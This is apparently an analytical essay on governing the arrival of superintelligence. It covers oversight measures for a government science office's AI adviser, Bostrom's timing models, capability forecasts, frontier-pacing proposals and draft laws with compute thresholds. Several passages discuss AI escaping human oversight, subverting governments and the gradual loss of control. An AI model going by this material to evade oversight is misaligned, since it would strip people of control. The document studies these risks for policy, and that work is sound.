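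**Liability.** Engineers check their calculations partly because they could lose their licence or pay damages if a bridge falls. A machine has no licence or savings, so liability has to fall on the company that built it or the office that used it. A company that expects to pay damages will test its product more carefully, but one with $2 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $200 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one. Courts also need to establish what went wrong. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, warns that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability shouldn't come at the expense of scrutiny. Courts must also be able to enforce their judgments, so liability can deter people from giving up control but can't restore control once a machine has taken it.

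Some work is easier to check than to produce. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a solution in a minute. This kind of checking holds up best once machines are more capable thinkers than people, because it doesn't depend on the honesty, motives or past of whoever did the work. Machine-checked proofs in Lean are the most favourable case, since a proof from a hostile machine would be just as good as one from a friendly machine.

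Few of the office's questions have answers like that. The office can add up a budget or run a new program on test cases. It can check parts of a laboratory's safety plan, such as whether the ventilation removes enough gas, and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. Outside mathematics, overseeing the machine itself is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

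Long-range strategy is the hard case for all four methods. Chess shows why checking fails. An average club player can verify a forced checkmate in three moves, because there are only a few replies to consider, but can't verify that giving up a knight now will win the game forty moves later. A ten-year plan to build alliances between ministries is similarly hard to verify, and unlike in chess, the other players change their aims, new players join, and nobody can replay the game. If a strategically superhuman agent proposed such a plan, people could check its facts and dated predictions, but they might not see what a particular step was for until it had worked.

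For strategy, people have to rely more on limiting what the machine can do than on judging its plans. The office can let it propose an alliance but have a person negotiate the terms, or release money for one stage at a time. These limits keep people in control only while they actually restrict the machine. If the minister approves every stage because nobody can find a reason to refuse, the machine is in effect running the whole strategy.

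The office can measure how much control people still have over the machine. Once a year, it could switch the machine off for a week and count the decisions it had to delay, then change one of the machine's aims and check whether its recommendations change as the minister intended. It could also count how many large awards people changed for reasons of their own. If a week's shutdown delays 20 decisions in year one and 300 in year four, the office is losing its ability to stop the machine, even if the machine has done everything the office asked.

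## Sorting decisions into those to make before and after

If each year's test shutdown delays more decisions than the last, some choices will be easier for the office to make in year one than in year eight. Others will turn out better if they wait until year eight, when more capable machines can help. The office has to decide which choices are which before the threshold, without knowing when it will come.

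Vinge claims that nobody can predict what happens after superintelligence arrives, because lesser minds can't predict greater ones. That seems to make sorting decisions into before and after a waste of time, since any plan for the period after would be guesswork.

### Predictions and starting conditions

The objection is sound when a plan depends on predicting particular actions. If the office could predict which project a far better adviser would recommend in year eight, it could fund that project today and do without the adviser. The office would be guessing if it divided year eight's money now among the fields it expects machines to favour.

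People can still choose the conditions for those actions. The drafters of a constitution can't foresee the laws that parliaments will pass a century later, but they can decide how many votes it takes to change the constitution. Similarly, the science office can decide who may change its machine's aims and whether it depends on a single supplier. Vinge doubted that people could prevent the change, but in the same 1993 essay he wrote that they had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and could make it less harmful.

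Choosing conditions also takes some prediction, since the office must expect one condition to turn out better than another, but a rough prediction is often enough. Raw data from old experiments will be worth having whether the machines of year eight are highly capable or disappointing, but a fixed price for machine-written reports in that year makes sense only if several guesses about costs are right.

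The objection is also weaker when the margin is small, because people can mostly follow the reasoning of an adviser who is slightly more capable than they are. It regains some force when a machine, or a minister, can rewrite the starting conditions, because those last only as long as somebody is able and willing to defend them.

### Four questions to ask of each decision

1. Can people reverse the choice later?
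2. Will waiting close it off?
3. Would abler thinkers do it better?
4. Will people be able to trust the answer and act on it?

Reversing a choice takes time as well as permission, and if AI is advancing quickly, a choice that takes three years to undo is close to permanent. The office could cancel a pilot grant scheme within months, but leaving a ten-year contract with one AI supplier might mean rebuilding every system that depends on it.

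Some opportunities disappear while people wait. Suppose the country has a melting glacier whose ice holds a record of past climate. A machine in year nine could analyse an ice core better than anyone can today, but it couldn't analyse ice that had already melted. Many retiring scientists know about failed experiments that nobody published, and that knowledge could also be lost.

Analysing the ice is a good example of work that abler thinkers would do better, but choosing what the country wants from its science is not, for the same reasons of value and legitimacy that apply to the minister's role.

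The question about trust is the easiest to forget. Suppose that in year seven a machine correctly advises the minister to close a popular laboratory. If nobody has kept a record of the machine's past advice, the minister can't tell that the advice is right or persuade the laboratory's defenders. The office would have waited seven years for an answer it couldn't use. It can prevent this by starting the record now.

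The answers can conflict. Nobody can drill the same glacier ice twice, and later scientists might choose better places to drill. But waiting would lose the chance to drill, so the office should drill now and leave part of each core untouched. If waiting would do little harm and more capable thinkers would decide better, the office should wait, provided that people will be able to trust the result. If a choice is easy to reverse, the office can make it now and treat it as provisional. How much weight to give a machine's judgment once a decision is due is a separate question, which depends on how its errors compare with people's.

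### When waiting wins

Suppose the country's laboratories all need a common format for research data. If the office chooses a format now, it has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well. If it waits and lets a later system choose, the chance is 90 per cent with a trustworthy system and 20 per cent with an untrustworthy one, which might pick a format that only its maker's products can read.

Write *p* for the chance that the later system is trustworthy. The chance of a good result from waiting is then:

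0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

Waiting wins if this is more than 0.6, so *p* has to exceed 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57 per cent.

The cut-off depends more on how often an untrustworthy system is right than on how often a trustworthy one is. If the trustworthy system were always right, the cut-off would fall only from 57 to 50 per cent, whereas it would fall to 25 per cent if the untrustworthy system were right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. An office that expects to leave decisions for later should therefore work on limiting the damage an untrustworthy system can do.

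Trustworthiness can also require several things at once. The system's aims must be right, its owner must not be tampering with its answers, and the answer must arrive in time. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of being met, given the others, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three are met. If any failure leaves the office with the 20 per cent result, it should decide now, even though it is fairly confident about each condition.

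The comparison changes if the office can choose a format now and replace it later. Suppose the office tests the later system before following its advice, and keeps the format it chose first if the system fails. The test passes 80 per cent of trustworthy systems and 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones. At *p* = 50 per cent, this approach gives a 70 per cent chance of a good result, compared with 60 per cent for a permanent early choice and 55 per cent for waiting.

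| Chance that the office can still replace its early choice | Trustworthiness at which waiting does better |
|---|---|
| None | Above 57% |
| 50% | Above 68% |
| Certain | Above 86% |

This is a strong case for early choices that people can revise, but it assumes that an office that waits will follow the machine without testing it. It could instead run the same test and choose for itself if the system failed. If its own judgment was still right 60 per cent of the time, it would do just as well as the office that chose early. The early choice is better if the laboratories need a format in the meantime, or if the people who could have chosen one have left by then.

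The arithmetic also gives every mistake equal weight. An office whose choice could lead to the loss of a glacier or a profession should compare the expected harm from each option, since a small chance of a permanent loss can outweigh a large chance of an inconvenience.

### Work to leave for abler successors

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the name "philosophy with a deadline" for the thinking that people need to finish before superintelligence arrives. He began with the idea that the value of a discovery is the value of having the knowledge sooner. A mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2025 would have given the world the proof one year sooner, because a proof made with AI followed in November 2026.

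The same reasoning can lower the estimated value of an ordinary research grant. Suppose a new material would save the country $10 million a year for 30 years. If people would discover it in year five and machines would otherwise discover it in year seven, the human discovery adds two years of savings, worth $20 million. The grant may still be worth funding, but an office that counted all 30 years would value the discovery at $300 million, which is 15 times too high.

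Bostrom concluded that people could leave some of the eternal questions to more competent successors, and should concentrate on making sure they have such successors. He looked for problems that people need to solve before the threshold and on which extra effort makes a large difference. He considered giving a machine a procedure for working out good aims instead of a finished list, which might let even much of ethics wait, though people would still have to get the procedure right before the threshold.

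This is good advice for a research office as long as its successors are competent and honest. If they aren't, the postponed questions may never be answered well. It also works better for theorems than for skills, because a theorem proved late is just as true, but a country that stops training researchers may be unable to check it.

In their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought consider what people can't leave for later. They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. People would face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship, claims to resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that might deserve moral consideration.

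MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could hand many of these problems to a superintelligence with the right aims. But some problems would arrive before it did. A weapon that a weaker AI helped to design could kill people before a stronger one had designed a defence. Some opportunities would also close early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space before any of them knows who will be able to get there first. And a group that had already seized power could ignore good advice or keep other people from getting it.

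Their argument lists problems that need early attention, where Bostrom's deadline is vague. But people may write bad rules for a technology they don't yet understand. A law on digital beings passed today could protect programs that feel nothing or leave out some that suffer. Where possible, early agreements should settle who decides and how to revise the decision, and leave the details open.

### When to cross the threshold

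The biggest timing question is when to build superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this from the point of view of people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but the patient will die without one, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that went well would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if:

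(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, people have to weigh the fall in risk against the deaths that occur while they wait. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 per cent of them die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Deaths during that year offset about 1.25 points of the gain, because 2.5 per cent of people die and half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. Waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk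 is about 19 per cent.

Faster progress on safety shortens the best delay, but so does very slow progress. If safety work removed nine tenths of the risk each year, less than two years would be enough. If it removed only a hundredth each year, the first year would lower the risk by half a point, less than the 1.25 points needed to justify waiting, so people would do better to launch at once. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is a single-digit number of years. Valuing the near future more than the distant future lengthens the delay, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better.

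His later models divide the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and putting it to wide use. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it is built, they can examine it directly and use it to help with safety work. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. Under many of the models' settings, the best course is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use.

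Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model, in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a system with a 20 per cent risk and 73 per cent for one with a 10 per cent risk. Three passes would therefore rule out a terrible system but hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. When tests are available, a rule that responds to their results works better than a launch date fixed beforehand, and the same is true of the science office's year-five review.

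The most serious objection is that the model leaves out everyone who isn't yet alive. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned to analyse the question from a perspective that includes them too, and that choosing the best timeline requires considering other factors. Those factors could reverse the model's conclusion. In 2003, he calculated that if all possible future lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

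The surgery comparison also assumes a patient who can consent. A company that launched a superintelligence would be making that choice for billions of people, many of whom would refuse. And people might get much of the medical benefit from narrower AI. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could delay the best launch date by decades, but he thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI takes decades to arrive.

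The mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to influence it can backfire. A planner might reasonably find the paper's structure more useful than its numbers, because it shows that the case for delay depends on how much safer each extra year makes AI, which nobody has reliably estimated.

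### Why the time to prepare may be short

The order in which machines overtake people matters for a planner, because machines that become the best AI researchers first can bring every other deadline forward. Becoming the best farmers first would not change the other deadlines.

The AI Futures Project describes how this could happen in stages. When an AI does all of a company's coding, the company can run experiments faster, but it soon runs short of computing power for them. Any further speedup then has to come from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A machine with better taste learns more from each experiment, including how to build a machine with even better taste.

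Whether this process keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better research taste makes them easier to find. Suppose AI's ability must double ten times to reach some milestone, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, all ten take just over three years. If each takes 10 per cent longer, all ten take almost sixteen years. In the project's simulations, the time from automated AI research to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, because in some runs progress stalls until companies get more computing power.

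Most preparation doesn't speed up with AI research. If AI makes four years of progress in two, a four-year doctorate still takes four years, and a parliament may still need two years to pass a law.

The project's forecasts changed a great deal during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because recent models had completed longer coding tasks than the forecasters expected. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. The November forecast then predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

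| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), made in April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, made in November 2026 |
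| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, made in November 2026 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30 per cent chance within a year of the Automated Coder, 60 per cent within three years (Lifland), made in December 2025 |

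In the project's model, the Automated Coder comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher. The forecast dates for the coder look too late because that forecast was made seven months before the one for the researcher.

The November forecast depends mostly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. They then extended recent trends in several ways to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. A simple projection of research taste gives July or September 2027, a projection from staff's self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028, and the project's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately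 slows AI down by much.

These methods agree fairly well, but the evidence behind them is weaker than their agreement suggests. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. That error is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about its cause.

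### Proposals to buy time

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could still want the ability to do so later.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He followed this with an outline for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his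 five proposals, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed outside ones would examine models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
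- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Häggström (2026) calls hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if people will lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

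Even that may overstate the delay, as Häggström acknowledges, because he assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but companies could keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one, a 90-day wait delays progress by only 45 days, since companies do in 90 days with the old model what they would have done in 45 with the new one. Six such waits would delay progress by about nine months, and six of Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay it by six weeks.

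Under Anthropic's version, staff can also use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. This resembles the short pause Bostrom recommends, when researchers have the real system and can learn about it quickly. Two or three months would give them a chance to find a serious fault before the model helped design its successor. Fourteen days seems too short for much of that work.

Amodei is reluctant to adopt the longer wait alone because of competition. According to Parekh, he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single 90-day wait could erase most of any lead Anthropic had. Anthropic has accepted shorter delays, though. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and meanwhile found and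 fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb. He adds that the rules wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

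The objection about small models seems weak if the law covers only companies at or near the frontier. But exempting everyone else creates a different problem, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks's point about fixed costs is stronger. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up trying to reach the frontier with $200 million would spend a quarter of its money. Lawmakers could reduce the larger company's advantage by having the government pay for the tests.

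*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related doubt about whether the AI industry should regulate itself. When Amodei made his September proposal, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A leader can gain from rules that slow everyone equally, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. That is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

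On the day Amodei's outline appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would apply to the machine's margin over people, so enforcing it would require deciding which people to compare the machine with and on which tasks, as any definition of the threshold does. According to VandeHei and Allen, companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new level. Permanent bans, or bans that end when some condition is met, raise further legal questions.

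Bostrom lists ways a pause could make things worse. People might pause too early, decide the pause was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move research into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended, before anyone had learned to live with weaker systems. Some of these problems also apply to a waiting period, but a wait tied to each new model is harder to mistime than one long pause because it begins only when there is a new system to study.

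The office shouldn't count on any of this extra time. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws by early December.

### Sorting the items of the science plan

The office can now put its questions to the items in the plan, including some that it might not have thought of as decisions.

| Item | When to decide | Main reason |
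|---|---|---|
| Drill the glacier and interview retiring scientists | Now | Waiting destroys the evidence |
| Analyse most of the ice | Later | Stored ice keeps, and machines will probably analyse it better |
| Set the country's aims for science | Now, with regular revision | Abler thinkers can't relieve voters and ministers of the choice |
| Decide who may change the machine's aims | Now | People may have less power to decide it later |
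| Sign a ten-year contract with one AI supplier | Don't sign; use short contracts | It is hard to reverse and closes off rival advice |
| Choose a common data format | Now, if laboratories can convert later | An early choice is useful in the meantime, and people can revise it |
| Build the laboratory | The site and shell now, most equipment later | Construction is slow, but equipment needs depend on who does the research |
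| Fund doctoral places | A minimum now, the rest year by year | Fields can lose their teachers, but the need for graduates is uncertain |
| Hand the choice of programmes to a machine | Later, if at all | The office needs a long record before people can trust the result |

Some of these items have to start early to make a later decision possible. The office can decide later whether to hand over programmes, but it has to start sealing the machine's recommendations each year beforehand, because nobody could create an honest record afterwards. Similarly, a short contract protects the office only if the office keeps its data in a form another supplier can use.

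The office could check the table by going through it twice, first assuming that machines become the best researchers in 2027 and then assuming 2050. The glacier, the supplier contract and control over the machine's aims keep their places in the table either way, but the laboratory and the doctoral places move. If the threshold comes in 2027, the country may need fewer benches and more computing power, but if it comes in 2050, a country that had cut its training would be short of scientists for two decades. The office should therefore pay for the laboratory and the doctoral places in stages. If a laboratory costs $100 million built all at once and $110 million built in two stages, and half the money goes on equipment, staging saves money on average when the chance of not needing that equipment is above roughly one in six.

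If the plan starts in 2027, the office should keep 2031 as the latest date for the year-five review, but hold it earlier if a machine reliably beats the council in an annual test. It should also write down now the questions the review will cover and who will chair it, because it will be in a hurry once it discovers that a machine is better than its advisers.

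## Writing the threshold into law

If a faulty test leads the science office to hold its review early, the office wastes a few meetings. A criminal law needs a more carefully defined trigger, because whether a developer goes to prison could depend on which side of the threshold a system is on.

Some proposed laws set the threshold by comparing the machine with people, as most definitions do, and some set it by what the machine could do to a government. Others rely on precursors, which are measurable resources, skills or activities that a law treats as signs that the threshold is near.

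### Comparing the machine with people

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories were worried about AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A petition can leave "essentially all" undefined, but if a law used the same wording, somebody would have to decide which tasks count and how many scientists make a consensus.

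In September 2025, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Under its definition, a superintelligent AI can match or exceed people at most tasks, can work alone for long periods, and might change itself in ways that escape human oversight. The bill doesn't ban such a system, but it would have the Department of Energy study how likely AI is to reach that point and draw up options, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

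The bill's duties instead apply when training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so nobody would have to argue in court about whether a system was superintelligent. Developers above that threshold would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy anything until they complied.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, applied the ban to AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Because of the word "match", the ban would cover human-level AI as well as superintelligence. The definition also included AI that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a developer could break the law with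 a system that had not yet reached it.

The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that the system must be one that "exceeds" human ability. Under that wording, a system that only equalled humans would be legal unless another part of the bill applied to it.

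"Most domains" still depends on how someone divides up the work. Suppose a department lists 20 domains and a machine beats people in nine of them, including mathematics. If the department then splits mathematics into five domains, and the machine leads in all five, it is ahead in 13 of 24 and becomes illegal, even though it hasn't improved. The word "human" also doesn't specify which people the machine is compared with.

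### What a system could do to the state

The Sanders-Casar bill's second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it is more capable than humans overall. The sponsors' earlier summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, has made this kind of test its whole definition. Section 3 of its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers this bill together with the American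 one.

Section 3 makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a court wouldn't have to choose a comparison group or count domains. It could apply to a system that was very bad at physics but could shut down hospitals' computers while evading the police, but not to one that could only prove theorems, even if it did so better than anyone in the world. Both results seem right for a law about security.

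But the definition's list of authorities leaves out Parliament and the courts, so a machine that corrupted court judgments might not be covered. The definition also fits badly with the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If ministers handed over their decisions one at a time, the machine would displace them, but a prosecutor would still have to show serious damage to security, and the witnesses would be the same ministers who had handed over the decisions.

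What a system "can" do also depends on its surroundings. The same software may be able to disable a badly defended ministry but not a well-defended one, so it might stop being a superintelligence in law if the ministry improved its defenses. The "strategically superhuman" milestone had the same difficulty with an agent that had no money and ran on a laptop.

### Acting before the threshold

A court can apply these definitions with confidence only to a system that exists, because nobody can test whether a machine beats people at most tasks until it is built. Even then, nobody can safely test whether it could overthrow a government. If the sponsors are right about the danger, a conviction at that stage would come too late. A law meant to prevent superintelligence therefore has to be triggered by earlier, less reliable signs.

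A law that relies on an unreliable warning sign can stop far more harmless training runs than dangerous ones. Suppose one in 200 large training runs would produce a superintelligence, and a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of harmless ones. In 1,000 runs, a law that stopped every run with the sign would stop between four and five dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless runs for each dangerous one. It would also miss a tenth of the dangerous runs.

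A law that acts on precursors to superintelligence will sometimes raise false alarms. Accepting many of them is reasonable if a dangerous training run could kill everybody, but not if "superintelligence" means an adviser slightly better than a council at choosing projects. The definition therefore still matters, because it determines how many false alarms are worth accepting.

The British draft uses three sorts of precursor. For resources, the home secretary would have to regulate compute, and the suppliers ministers chose to regulate would keep a register of who used their chips, how much and for what. The draft sets no limit on the amount of compute.

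The skills it lists are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An AI counts as having a skill if it can exercise that skill "independently". People may still be involved if they only supply resources or follow the system's directions. This is a sensible rule, because an AI shouldn't escape the law by hiring people to do its work.

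Developers could be prosecuted for improving a listed skill, but not merely because a model has one. Deliberately making a model materially better at hacking, for example, would count as helping to develop a superintelligence and carry a sentence of up to life in prison. If the improvement was accidental, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence, and the developer's guilt would depend on whether it had properly considered that risk and taken reasonable care.

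A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. The draft accounts for this by requiring ministers to write rules on skills that carry over, on filtering training data, and on what training may reward. Even so, it could make almost any stronger general-purpose model legally risky, and it doesn't specify how capable a model may be.

The remaining precursor is automated AI research. Developers would commit an offence if they had AI do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving the aims and methods before each important stage. This ban targets the feedback loop that could shorten everyone else's time to prepare, and it is the part of the draft most likely to affect what companies already do.

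This part of the draft could even affect the science office, because it binds government departments too and the activities it covers include selecting and prioritising hypotheses for AI research. Suppose a British office let its machine award small grants under published aims, and some went to AI laboratories. If nobody approved the machine's choices beforehand, an official could have a serious legal problem. The office could avoid this by excluding AI research from the machine's grants or having a person approve each batch.

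### Compute limits

Training compute has an advantage over skills because a regulator can estimate it before a run starts. The Sanders-Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. According to Stan, the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

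An earlier, blunter proposal from Sanders, the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Data centres are easy to inspect, but the same one can be used to train a dangerous model or manage a hospital's records, so a ban on construction would limit both uses.

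Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement with much lower limits. The United States and China would lead it. Member countries would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a secret cluster of 16 could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

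The thresholds in these proposals differ by a factor of a hundred. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be too small for S. 2938's testing programme, but the Sanders-Casar bill would pause it, and it would be 50 times over the limit in the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues chose that low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. Two models available in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had used four or five times as much compute as it allows.

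Any fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. If better methods made each operation three times as useful every year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match DeepSeek-R1's training within about 15 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the coalition change the limits and would restrict research on better algorithms. Research is much harder to police than chips because it can be done on a whiteboard. They propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

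### Duties, penalties and status

| Proposal | Main duty | Heaviest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Governments should ban superintelligence until its two conditions are met | None | Public statement |
| S. 2938 | Join federal testing before deploying advanced AI | Fine of at least $1 million a day | In committee |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Never build or deploy superintelligence; get federal approval for advanced AI | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies | Introduced, not passed |
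| British bill | Never build, deploy or operate superintelligence; take precautions against precursors | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Proposed, without government backing |
| Draft international agreement | Stay under the limits on training, chips and research | Sanctions, and action to disrupt forbidden projects | Research proposal |

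For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the British fine could reach $5 billion, plus nearly $7 million for each day the offence continued. The minimum fine under S. 2938 would be $365 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of turnover. A company that expected to win a race might pay that minimum. The British draft would also have courts order the destruction of the model, its training data and its code, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

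In ControlAI's British draft, the provision that sets the fine for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about how often ministers must review their reasoning. Parliament could easily fix the error, but if nobody noticed it, a court might refuse to impose the fine.

Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on S. 2938 since the day Hawley introduced it. Both American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In September, Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress.

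### Three systems under each rule

The rules are easier to compare when applied to three systems: a chess engine that beats every human player, a leading general-purpose model of late 2026, and 1,000 copies of that model working together on shared tasks.

| Rule | Chess engine | Leading model | 1,000 coordinated copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered yet | Misses AI that leads at most tasks but not nearly all |
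| S. 2938, compute trigger | Not covered | Almost certainly covered | No different from one copy | Misses capable models that needed less training |
| Sanders-Casar, as announced | Not covered | Probably banned | Probably banned | Also bans human-level AI |
| Sanders-Casar, as introduced: comparison with people | Not covered | Depends on who "human" means | More likely banned, if the group is one system | Depends on how officials count domains |
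| Sanders-Casar, as introduced: disempowerment | Not covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain | Nobody can safely test it |
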